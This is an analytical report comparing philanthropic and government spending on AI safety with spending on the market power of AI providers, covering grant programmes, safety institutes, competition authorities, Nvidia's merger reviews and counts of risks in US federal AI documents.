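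AI appeared in these grant descriptions later, usually as one item in a list. In April 2025 the Ford Foundation approved $112,500 over two years for Governing for Impact, which does legal analysis of regulation, "with an emphasis on tech, labor, AI, and competition policy". If the four subjects got equal shares, competition policy would receive about $14,000 a year, and only some of that would concern AI. A year earlier the Ford Foundation had given the American Economic Liberties Project $25,000 in general support, which the group could spend on AI, other subjects or overhead.

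### The market power fellowships

The European AI & Society Fund pools money from several foundations, and a single staff makes the grants. In November 2024 it chose eight teams, with 14 members in all, to study market power in AI (European AI & Society Fund, *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows*). The Open Society Foundations paid for the programme.

| Fellows | Subject | Grant |
|---|---|---|
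| Margarida Silva | The suppliers and investors behind generative AI startups | $70,000 |
| Yung Au and Srujana Katta | Military use of general-purpose AI | $70,000 |
| Isha Suri, Shyam Krishnakumar and Titiksha Vashist | Open cloud computing as an alternative to the large providers | $69,500 |
| David Gray Widder | Cloud firms' investments in AI startups | $65,000 |
| Jim Thomas | Technology firms' move into genetic engineering | $62,700 |
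| Louis Boyd-Madsen, Gabriele Di Donfrancesco and Clément Pouré | Algorithmic trading in Europe's energy market | $53,096 |
| Nicolas Eschenbaum | Market shares and dependencies among AI models | $48,400 |
| Friso Bostoen and Giorgio Monti | Fair markets for AI training data | $40,480 |
| **Total** | | **$479,176** |

All eight projects count as market-power work here because the programme is named for that subject. A stricter count might include only the studies by Silva, Suri's team, Widder and Eschenbaum, which deal directly with the supply of computing and models. Those studies received $252,900, about half the money. The energy project is the most doubtful because it is more about traders who use algorithms than about companies that sell AI.

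The eight places attracted 201 applicants. At the average grant of $60,000, funding all of them would have cost about $12 million. Many proposals may have been weak, but with so many applicants, a lack of money seems to limit this research more than a lack of interested people. AI safety funders, by contrast, report a shortage of grantmakers.

The programme also depended on an American foundation, which is common among European watchdog groups. Scott and Woods (2026), in *Europe's Digital Sovereignty Has a Funding Gap*, warn that the EU relies on outside groups for evidence to enforce its digital rules, and that those groups rely heavily on American funding. If a few American funders change their priorities, European regulators could lose some of the research they use in cases against American companies.

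### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is much larger, at least in pledged money. In October 2025, ten American foundations promised to spend $500 million on AI over five years: Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard and the Siegel Family Endowment. The Chronicle of Philanthropy ran an Associated Press story about the pledge under the headline *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), which could lead readers to expect a campaign against monopoly.

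The MacArthur Foundation lists five fields: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each partner makes grants in at least one. Competition is not on the list, though a foundation could fit it under democracy or the economy. The stated aim for labour and the economy is for AI to enhance people's work, not replace it. Security covers risks ranging from driverless cars to automated credit decisions.

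The partners can spend the money through a pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages, or through "aligned" grants from their own budgets. MacArthur describes the $500 million as new investment, but the pledge is hard to check because a foundation that already supports schools or artists could count an aligned grant it would have made anyway.

The pooled fund made its first announcement on 12 May 2026, the date given in the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Of the $18 million, $8 million went to named recipients that day. Ten organisations got $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a programme led by the research institute Data & Society that will hold community discussions about AI in public libraries. The other $10 million was for an open call later in the year.

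None of these grants has competition among AI providers as its stated purpose. The closest are two of the $500,000 awards described in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. One funds the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, to study accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. The other funds TechEquity, an advocacy group, to hold the industry accountable for "building widespread economic prosperity". Under the rule used here, neither counts as market-power work, so the total is zero. Counting both in full would bring it to $1 million, or an eighth of the money awarded.

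The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in aligned grants to eight organisations, including $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and $1 million for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth to measure AI's effects on the economy and workforce. Both groups have worked on corporate power, and Equitable Growth was in the Anti-Monopoly Fund's first round of grants, but their new MacArthur grants are for other subjects.

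The $10 million open call is unlikely to change this. Humanity AI (2026) launched it on 10 September and took applications until 21 October in three areas: education, labour and the economy, and culture. The *Open Call for Proposals* offers between $75,000 and $1 million for projects led by affected communities and excludes projects that consist mainly of research. An economist's study of cloud prices would therefore not qualify, but a project by workers to challenge surveillance software might. Projects that use AI models get priority if the models have published weights, so the call could shift a little business away from closed providers.

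The Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* presents the funders' grants as a way to shift power towards the public. Power here means a say in how people build and use AI, which is different from market power. For example, a school district could write good rules for chatbots and still have to buy them from the same few companies.

### Power concentration

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, has funded 13 projects on how AI could concentrate power. Its page *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* gives a budget of up to $4 million, but a total of about $5.6 million has also been reported. The higher figure would average about $431,000 per project, within the $100,000 to $500,000 that FLI expected to pay for each.

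One project deals directly with competition law. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law & AI are writing a framework for how American agencies should weigh national security in antitrust decisions about AI companies. The news organisations CalMatters and The Markup are tracking AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. OpenMined is building a system that would let publishers keep control of their data and charge AI companies for each query.

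Other projects are closer to safety research. The Center for AI Safety is seeking research on safeguards that users can't easily remove from open-weight models. If such safeguards worked, more developers could release their weights without making misuse much easier, which might both reduce risk and weaken the largest providers. Further grants cover mass surveillance, authoritarian government and voter manipulation.

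These grants are mixed work because FLI defines power concentration to include corporate monopoly, political tyranny and rule by uncontrolled AI. The grant conditions also reflect FLI's focus on safety. FLI warned that it probably wouldn't support applicants who dismissed the need for advanced AI to be safe, or projects that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms". A proposal to expand ordinary antitrust enforcement would have struggled to meet the second condition, even if it suited the Anti-Monopoly Fund. FLI also funded a related project, "Unmasking AI", through its *2025 Grants*, which it lists separately. The project examines relations between large technology companies and governments alongside other threats from AI.

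### What the money has produced

*AI & Market Power*, published by the European AI & Society Fund, summarises the market power fellows' findings on how cloud firms make AI developers depend on them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the cloud layer, dominate the distribution of models and shape the startup market through their investments. Developers become more dependent with each investment round and each grant of cloud credits, so remedies become harder the longer authorities wait. The Fund also warns that "sovereign AI" programmes, through which governments pay for domestic AI capacity, could send public money to the same dominant firms.

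Some of the projects go beyond what the FTC staff had already described. Franz reports in *How our AI & Market Power Fellows are fighting back* that Silva studied the supply chain and identified Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia as the real winners of the AI race. Eschenbaum searched public software repositories to see which AI services developers build into their programs. This measures market share without relying on companies' sales figures, but it misses private repositories, where most large businesses keep their software. Bostoen and Monti are designing a market in which AI developers would pay for training data, including data from small creators who can't negotiate their own deals. Such payments might also favour the largest AI companies, which could afford them most easily.

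The fellows had at most $70,000 each and, unlike the FTC, no power to demand documents. They could trace who invested in whom, but they usually could not see a contract's exclusivity terms. Another limitation is that the summaries come from the programme's sponsors. The Fund's strategy holds that a few technology giants have "captured" the direction of AI, and Franz led the creation of the fellowships.

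AI Now reached a similar view of Europe. In a series published with the institute, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, argue that even successful European AI companies pass much of their value to American laboratories and cloud firms. They doubt that subsidies for computing centres and startups will help, because these leave market incentives unchanged and a successful startup can still sell itself to a large American company. Their agreement with the fellows is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two groups move in the same circles and Franz quotes AI Now's work to explain why the fellowships matter.

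The Open Markets Institute's November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, concerns AI agents that shop, book travel and handle messages for their users. Colville (2026) argues in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that a rival without an email service or an operating system can't offer the same convenience as Google or Microsoft. Google can connect its assistant to 29 of its own products, including Android, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, and Microsoft can connect Copilot to 18. Once an agent holds a person's messages, calendar and payment details, switching becomes inconvenient, and the agent's provider could charge shops high commissions or steer users towards advertisers. Control over news and essential services could also give the provider political power.

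Colville accepts that these dangers are much smaller if people can easily change agents, so the argument depends on lock-in that has yet to develop. The major companies all launched their consumer agents only in mid-2026. In the card data that Egan and colleagues analysed, households cancelled AI subscriptions at a high rate, but most of those subscriptions were for chatbots, which are involved in much less of a customer's life than an agent would be. The report is best read as a warning about a market that is just forming. A count of AI grants can leave out AI competition work like this, since general support for Open Markets could have paid for it.

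Effects on policy are harder to attribute to any grant. The Economic Security Project cites Lina Khan's confirmation as FTC chair in 2021 as one sign of the movement's progress. Her appointment gave the movement an ally with authority over AI companies, and the FTC ordered its study of AI partnerships during her term. But nobody can say how much a $10 million fund contributed to the president's decision to nominate her or the Senate's vote to confirm her.

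### The comparison for 2025

The table compares giving for work on AI market power with giving for AI safety in 2025, the last full year. The narrow column includes only work on AI market power. The two wide columns also include anti-monopoly grants, public-interest AI and the mixed projects. The first wide column uses funders' announced grants, and the second uses yearly shares of their larger pledges and totals.

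| $ million, 2025 | Narrow | Wide, announced grants | Wide, with pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power fellowships | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ford, Governing for Impact | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Humanity AI | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| European AI & Society Fund, other work | 0 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Future of Life Institute, power concentration | 0 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Anti-Monopoly Fund | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| **Total** | **0.5** | **13.9** | **117.1** |
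| **Safety dollars for each dollar** | **810–1,160** | **28–40** | **3.3–4.7** |

The fellowships were awarded in November 2024, but they appear under 2025 because most of the research took place after that. If they were counted by award date, the narrow total for 2025 would be zero. Humanity AI's $10 million figure consists of MacArthur's aligned grants and assumes they were made in 2025. Its $100 million figure is a fifth of the five-year pledge. The European AI & Society Fund awarded €2 million to projects on accountability for AI harms, and separately reported raising €10 million over 18 months, or about $7.7 million a year. FLI planned to award at least $1 million. The last column assumes that the Anti-Monopoly Fund kept up its earlier pace.

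Safety commitments roughly tripled in 2026, while Humanity AI's pledge, if spread evenly, would still provide $100 million. Under the most generous version of the wide count, safety funding would then be 10 to 15 times market-power funding. Comparing dollars exaggerates the difference in the number of people at work, because safety laboratories buy expensive computing, while the fellowships supported 14 people for about $34,000 each.

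The narrow total is so small that one unknown grant could greatly increase it. A $5 million gift for research on AI competition would cut the ratio to between 71 and 101 to one. Such money is most likely to be found in general support grants. If AI Now, Open Markets and the American Economic Liberties Project each spent $2 million a year on competition in AI, the ratio would be between 60 and 85 to one. Safety would still get far more, but it would be wrong to claim that market power gets almost nothing.

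Searching grants by label also misses some funding. The Transparency and Accountability Initiative's *Trends in Funding to Anti-Corporate Capture Scan* found only seven funders in grant databases that had supported projects mentioning "corporate capture", or undue company influence over public decisions, between 2018 and 2023. Many other funders filed similar work under the environment, human rights or labour. The scan also found that most anti-monopoly funding is in the United States, so gaps in American records matter most. The table also includes no money from the Economic Democracy Fund, another funder in this field. If that fund gave $5 million a year, the middle column's ratio would fall to between 21 and 29 to one.

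The wide count depends more on how broadly public-interest AI is defined. The OpenAI Foundation gives unrestricted grants to local charities, arts groups and newsrooms that want to explore AI, and they can use any company's tools or none. These grants, about $41 million in 2025, resemble some of Humanity AI's work. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders have promised $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. Adding both would raise the largest wide total to $225 million and cut the ratio to about two to one, but none of the added money would fund work on competition between AI providers.

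## Public agencies: safety institutes and competition authorities

Government budgets, like philanthropy, appear to favor AI safety over work on the market power of AI providers. American and British competition authorities receive about $820 million a year, roughly nine times as much as the two countries' AI safety institutes, but they police the whole economy, and AI is a small part of their work. If AI accounts for between 2% and 10% of what they spend on competition, the safety institutes receive 1.5 to 7.5 times as much as the authorities spend on AI competition work.

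Britain spends several times more on testing AI models than on competition in AI, while the United States probably spends at least as much on competition as on testing.

### Budgets and staff

The best figures are for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In its budget memorandum to Parliament, DSIT (2026) gave AISI £60 million for research and development in 2026–27, £9 million less than a year earlier. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) put AISI's funding at £240 million within a four-year settlement, an average of £60 million a year, and reported more than 100 technical staff.

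The government reversed the cut in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. If the money is spread evenly over the last three years of the settlement, AISI's budget will rise to £100 million a year. The £120 million is worth about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, almost exactly what Coefficient Giving committed to one research organisation, Resolution, in 2026.

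Ministers also cite a much larger sum, the £500 million that the Budget added for testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Most of it will not go to AISI. One item, a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, could count as safety spending because it defends against misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, which makes the government partly dependent on companies whose products it tests.

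The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in fiscal year 2024. No law establishes CAISI, so a future administration could close or reshape it without Congress's approval. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

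The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital department. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some of them promote the use of AI, so counting the whole office would overstate the number who work on safety.

| Agency | Budget | Staff | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million | Over 100 technical staff | 2026–27 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Within NIST's total | Fiscal 2024 |
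| EU AI Office | Within the digital department's budget | Over 125 | 2025 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | $426 million | About 1,200 | Fiscal 2025 |
| US Justice Department, Antitrust Division | $233 million | About 800 | Fiscal 2025 |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | About £120 million | About 1,000 | 2025 |
| European Commission, competition department | Within the Commission's budget | About 900 | 2025 |

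These rounded figures cover different years and could be off by a tenth or more. American budgets for fiscal 2027 are also unsettled. Congress was still negotiating them in the autumn, and the temporary funding law expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### How much of it goes to AI

Competition authorities seldom report how much they spend on AI. The FTC's total spending is an especially misleading measure of its work on market power because about half of it pays for consumer protection. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that the FTC opened in September 2026. The investigation concerns harm to people who use AI products, so an investigator could work on it for a year without examining market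 power.

Half of the FTC's budget ($213 million) plus all of the Antitrust Division's ($233 million) therefore gives a US estimate of $446 million a year for competition work of all kinds. If 2% of that goes to AI and cloud computing, the two agencies spend about $9 million a year on them, and if 10% does, they spend about $45 million.

Both percentages are assumptions, but staff numbers allow a rough check. Half of the FTC's staff plus the whole Antitrust Division comes to about 1,400 people. Two per cent is 28, enough for two teams of 14, and the press has reported two large American investigations of AI chip suppliers. Ten per cent is 140, which would require several secret investigations or counting lawyers on older cases that now affect AI. In the Justice Department's search case against Google, for example, a judge in 2025 barred exclusive distribution deals for Google's Gemini assistant.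 The lower percentage fits the public record better, though agencies usually keep investigations confidential until they sue or settle.

Applying the same percentages elsewhere gives this comparison, with staff in place of money for the EU:

| | Safety body | Competition work on AI, low to high | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million | £2.4 million to £12 million | Safety, by 5 to 25 times |
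| United States | $10 million | $9 million to $45 million | From about equal to competition by 4.5 times |
| European Union | 125 staff | 18 to 90 staff | Safety, by 1.4 to 7 times |

The American row is the least certain. CAISI's figure is two years old and leaves out safety research funded by the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation. A CAISI budget of $30 million would fall in the middle of the competition range. If only half of the EU AI Office's staff worked on safety, those roughly 63 people would also fall within the competition range. The British result is more robust. Even if the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent a quarter of its budget on AI, AISI's budget would still be twice that amount.

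Public money matters more to work on market power than these ratios suggest, because philanthropy contributes so little. Even the low American estimate of $9 million is nearly 19 times the total for the European fellowships on AI market power. Foundations also fund safety research heavily. AISI's £60 million (about $80 million) is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety in 2025. Safety researchers who lost public funding could therefore apply to a foundation, while a government that cut its competition budget would remove most of the money for examining AI suppliers.

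### What the agencies can do

AISI needs companies' consent to test their models. The major developers have agreed to testing, often before release, and AISI's tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that only new legislation could give it one.

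In September 2026 the White House asked AI developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A delay that long could take up most of the time between the end of a model's training and its release, when testers' findings are most useful. AISI could do little about the delay because the developers were not obliged to give it access and their own government had made the request.

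Advice can still influence governments. At the end of November, AISI briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the danger that AI systems would soon help build their successors with little human involvement. Burnham had the institute publish its letter, set up a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the G20's agenda. AISI will also publish proposals for international standards. But Burnham could only ask the companies for openness and offer them AISI's help with evaluation.

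Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access, and suggest that it help build a British market for AI assurance, in which firms check other companies' AI systems for a fee. AISI already gives away Inspect, a software tool for running tests, and several other safety institutes use it. A common free tool would make it cheaper to start an assurance firm. It would also give AISI some influence that no developer could withdraw, though it wouldn't replace tests of unreleased models.

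The EU AI Office has stronger powers than AISI or CAISI because it helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information from model providers and fine them. Its staff can therefore do part of their work even if a company doesn't volunteer to cooperate.

Competition authorities have had such powers for decades. They can order firms to hand over internal documents, as the FTC did for its study of cloud partnerships. The European Commission and the CMA can prohibit a merger themselves, subject to appeal, whereas the FTC and the Justice Department have to persuade a judge to stop one. All of them can accept a promise from the merging firms, such as continued supply to a rival, and make it binding. The Commission and the CMA can also fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for abusing a dominant position.

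A small team with these powers can change the structure of an industry. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later. Regulators in Britain and the EU had also raised objections, so the FTC was not solely responsible for the outcome. If the merger had gone through, one company would now own both the leading AI chips and the processor designs that many of its rivals license. A safety institute that only tests and advises could not have prevented such a deal, even with a large budget.

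Competition authorities' powers are slow to take effect, and officials may choose not to use them. An investigation can last for years, during which developers release several generations of models. The authorities must then prove their case with evidence about a market that may have changed by the time of the hearing. A safety tester can find a flaw in days, and the developer may fix it before release.

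In the United States, a Supreme Court decision has made the FTC as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department already was, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. This weakens one argument for having two antitrust agencies, which is that an independent commission might pursue a case that a president preferred to drop. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has defended the FTC's role. Both agencies keep their legal powers, but a president who wants faster AI development now has more control over how both use them.

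### Nvidia and Arm

The most important open merger case is Nvidia's planned purchase of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, announced in September at a price of $12.93 billion. That price includes $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion to keep employees (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). Hugging Face hosts more than three million models and half a million datasets, and more than 18 million developers use it. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

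The Justice Department has been asking other companies whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia and Hugging Face hardly compete, so the worry is about how Nvidia could use the platform against rival chipmakers. Developers who download a model from Hugging Face often also download software from it to run the model. Nvidia could make that software work first, or best, on its own chips. If a model ran slowly on AMD's chips for its first three months, many developers would buy Nvidia's instead, even if AMD's hardware were just as good. Nvidia would also see early which models were becoming popular and which companies were using them.

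Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to other chip, cloud and AI suppliers, and it presents the platform as an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's. It has a commercial reason to keep that promise. Anyone who runs an open model needs chips, usually Nvidia's, so Nvidia gains when the platform attracts more users. Developers could also copy their models to another site if Nvidia began to favour its own products, although moving the community of 18 million people would be much harder.

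A voluntary promise gives rivals little protection if Nvidia's interests change. By late October the Justice Department had not publicly challenged the deal or issued a "second request", the demand for detailed evidence that begins an in-depth American merger review. If the department decides that the risk is real but manageable, it could ask for a binding commitment that rival chips get equal support. Enforcing that commitment would require monitoring technical decisions inside Hugging Face for years, which is difficult for an agency with few engineers.

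Hess (2026) reports in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* that the Hugging Face inquiry runs alongside an older investigation of Nvidia's wider conduct. The Biden administration began that investigation and the Trump administration has continued it. Drawing on Reuters, 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are examining Nvidia's investments, sales methods and several deals, including its 2025 purchase of SchedMD. SchedMD's open-source software assigns jobs to the processors in supercomputers, including some used for national security.

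Another part of the investigation concerns Groq, a chip startup whose technology Nvidia licensed and whose engineers it recruited. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, a practice competition lawyers call tying. Suppose a cloud firm needs 100,000 Nvidia chips and can get only 60,000. If Nvidia offers the other 40,000 on condition that the firm also buys its network switches, its strength in AI chips could win it a sale in the switch market even if a rival's switches are better and cheaper.

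The investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and may end without a lawsuit. A Justice Department spokesperson declined to comment on active matters but said the department would keep prioritizing the development of superintelligence for the benefit of Americans. That could mean protecting competition among AI suppliers or avoiding anything that might slow the largest supplier. 鲍 found no sign that President Trump was personally involved.

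The FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm, which Nvidia once tried to buy, is using its control over processor designs to gain an advantage in data-centre chips (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). Arm long licensed its designs to other chipmakers without selling chips in competition with them. A licensor that starts to make its own chips has a reason to raise its customers' fees, delay their access to new designs or refuse to renew their licences. The concern resembles the one about Google renting computing to developers that compete with its models, but arises one layer lower in the supply chain.

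### Cloud and AI cases in Europe

The main European concern about the cloud is that customers can't easily switch providers. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished a two-year investigation of the British cloud market and found that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. It recommended a further inquiry into whether Amazon and Microsoft needed special rules under a new British law for powerful digital firms.

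The European Commission began three inquiries into cloud computing in November 2025 under its Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses have to use to reach customers. In two of them, the Commission examined whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they don't meet the law's usual numerical tests. In the third, it examined whether the law's rules, written mainly for app stores, search engines and social networks, suit cloud computing. The Commission wanted to finish the first two within about a year.

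In a passage that Bologa quotes, Gail Slater, who used to run the Antitrust Division, imagines a harm that such rules could prevent, in which a dominant cloud provider favours its own AI products through lower prices, better access to computing or technical links between its services. A general ban on favouritism would apply to every rival at once, whereas an ordinary antitrust case would have to prove harm from each practice. But a broad rule might also prohibit a discount or a technical link that customers like.

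In December 2025 the Commission opened two antitrust cases about AI itself. One concerned Meta's terms for businesses on WhatsApp, which would have kept rival AI assistants off the service. The other concerned Google's use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI products. Both cases test whether a company can use its position in an older market, messaging or search, to get ahead in AI. They have little to do with the supply of computing, so the number of AI cases would be a poor measure of how closely the Commission watches chip and cloud providers.

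### How small companies escape merger review

Hugging Face may be too small for European regulators to review a merger involving it. The Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in annual EU turnover and the companies' combined worldwide turnover is much higher. Hugging Face has worldwide revenue of about $150 million, according to Bologa, so it would fall short even if all of that came from the EU. An alternative test lowers the EU figure to €100 million but adds conditions in at least three member states. Hugging Face could pass that test only if most of its revenue came from the EU.

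Turnover is a poor guide to an AI company's importance. Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual turnover, which suggests that the platform's users and position matter far more than its current sales. A young laboratory might have no turnover while it trains its first model. Buying a company at that stage is also the easiest way to remove a future rival, because the buyer pays less and the law is least likely to require a review.

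From 2021, the Commission worked around this problem by encouraging national authorities to refer deals to it under Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation, even when their own laws didn't cover those deals. The EU's highest court ended that practice in September 2024. National authorities then withdrew their requests for the Commission to review Microsoft's agreement with Inflection, an AI startup. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology, and the Commission had considered the arrangement a merger.

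Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai tested the European Commission's remaining power to review small deals. Nvidia agreed in 2024 to buy the Israeli company, which makes software for sharing AI chips among many computing jobs, for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's turnover was too low for an ordinary European review, but Italian law allows the national authority to "call in" a smaller deal that may harm competition. Italy used that power and then referred the deal to the Commission, which approved it without conditions in December 2024.

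Nvidia won approval to buy Run:ai but still challenged the Commission's review in court, which makes sense only in light of later deals. If the court finds that the Commission had no right to review the purchase, Nvidia and other large buyers could complete similar purchases without the risk that a national authority would call them in and refer them to the Commission. If the Commission wins, more countries may adopt call-in powers, and almost any acquisition of an AI startup could lead to a European review. A ruling is due in December 2026, before Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face.

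Ten civil society organisations have urged European authorities to investigate that purchase. They fear that Europe could replace its dependence on a few model providers with dependence on one chipmaker. Whatever the court decides about Run:ai, there are other routes to a review. German and Austrian law also consider the price of a deal, with thresholds of €400 million and €200 million respectively, if the target does enough business in the country. If a deal meets its national test, either authority could refer it to the Commission. Britain can examine a purchase by a firm with at least a third of a market and £350 million of British turnover if the target has some link to the country, even if the target sells very little.

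Low thresholds also have drawbacks. Founders and investors often count on selling a startup to a larger company, and they will invest less if any sale might face a year of uncertainty. Authorities would also have to review many harmless deals. If a basic review takes four officials three months, it uses a year of one person's time. The Commission has 18 people working on AI by the low estimate, so they could complete 18 such reviews a year, with nobody left for the cloud or WhatsApp cases. A call-in power avoids much of that work because officials choose which deals to review, but companies then find it hard to predict which deals officials will choose.

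American law covers an acquisition of Hugging Face more easily because its filing threshold depends mainly on the value of the transaction, about $130 million in 2026. Buying a startup with no revenue can therefore trigger a review if the price is high enough. The American rules are weaker in how they define an acquisition. Nvidia's $17 billion agreement with Groq combined a licence with the recruitment of engineers. *DOJ probes Nvidia’s $17B Groq AI licensing deal over antitrust evasion concerns* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose that form to avoid a merger review. After such a deal, the startup still exists and owns its technology, but the people who might have turned it into a rival work for the buyer.

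In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team amounted to a merger under British law, which showed that regulators can review a deal as a merger even when it isn't structured as one. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

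## What AI bills and laws cover

Bills and laws about AI seldom deal with the market power of the companies that supply it. Of 684 US federal documents on AI, 332 mention security weaknesses in AI systems, while 21 mention the concentration of power and wealth. But these counts leave out general competition law, including the statutes used in the Nvidia investigations. European legislators have written new rules for both concerns, and the rules on market power carry larger fines.

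### Which risks federal documents mention

The counts come from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, bills and standards that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET used a language model to score the documents on 24 types of risk. A document got a 1 if it never mentioned the risk, a 2 if it mentioned it briefly without specific measures, and a 3 if it set out detailed measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The latest version, announced in April in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), covers more than 1,000 documents.

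The risks covered in the most documents were security weaknesses, governance failure (rules and oversight not keeping up with AI), unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Power centralisation was among the five least covered risks, along with AI welfare, interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human work and environmental harm.

The project's summary gives only this ranking. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, published the counts for the federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These are the figures that bear most on safety and market power:

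| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 |
| Unreliable or inadequate performance | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| An unsafe race between developers or states | 251 | 36.7% | 41 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
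| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |

One document can appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added together. The row about an unsafe race is easy to mistake for market power because Hung and colleagues call it "competitive dynamics". It covers the worry that developers or states rushing to beat each other will release unsafe systems, which has little to do with monopoly. Counting it as market power could raise that total from 21 documents to as many as 272.

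Most of the attention to safety goes to security and reliability. A single clause telling an agency to protect its AI software from hackers would put a document in the top row. Loss of human control, the risk that worries many safety funders most, appears in 38 documents, less than twice the number that mention power centralisation. Congress and federal agencies have written a lot about whether AI works properly, but very little about AI systems that resist control or companies that dominate the market.

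The 21 documents are also a loose measure of attention to market power. The category covers any case where people who control AI gather power or resources, or where the benefits are divided unfairly, so some of the 21 may have nothing to do with competition. The scoring could also miss relevant texts, because a document counts only if it addresses the risk itself. A bill that required an agency to buy cloud services from several suppliers might not count if it didn't mention the danger of depending on one.

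It is hard to know how accurately the language model applied these rules. In the pilot, CSET and the MIT researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If 3% of documents mention power centralisation, six random documents would include an average of 0.2 that do, far too few to show how often the model overlooks it. Still, ordinary mistakes would not close the gap. If the model had missed power centralisation in one in twenty of the other 663 federal documents, the corrected total would be 54, about a sixth of the total for security. The MIT researchers also found that the model gave too much credit to documents with general language about governance, which may have inflated the count for governance failure.

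The archive's division of long laws also distorts the counts. The National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set military policy, contains scattered provisions on AI, and AGORA treats each one as a separate document. A defence act with 20 sections on AI would count 20 times, while an antitrust bill would count once. This helps explain why 415 of the 684 documents mention national security, and it probably adds to the lead of security weaknesses over other risks.

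An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, also found little coverage of economic risks. Prominent AI policies averaged 0.30 for economic and systemic risks, the lowest score of eight categories. Alignment and control scored highest, at 1.04, whereas few of the federal documents mention AI pursuing its own goals. The most likely explanation for this difference is the choice of texts, since a well-known AI policy is more likely to concern the most advanced models than a routine clause in a defence act is.

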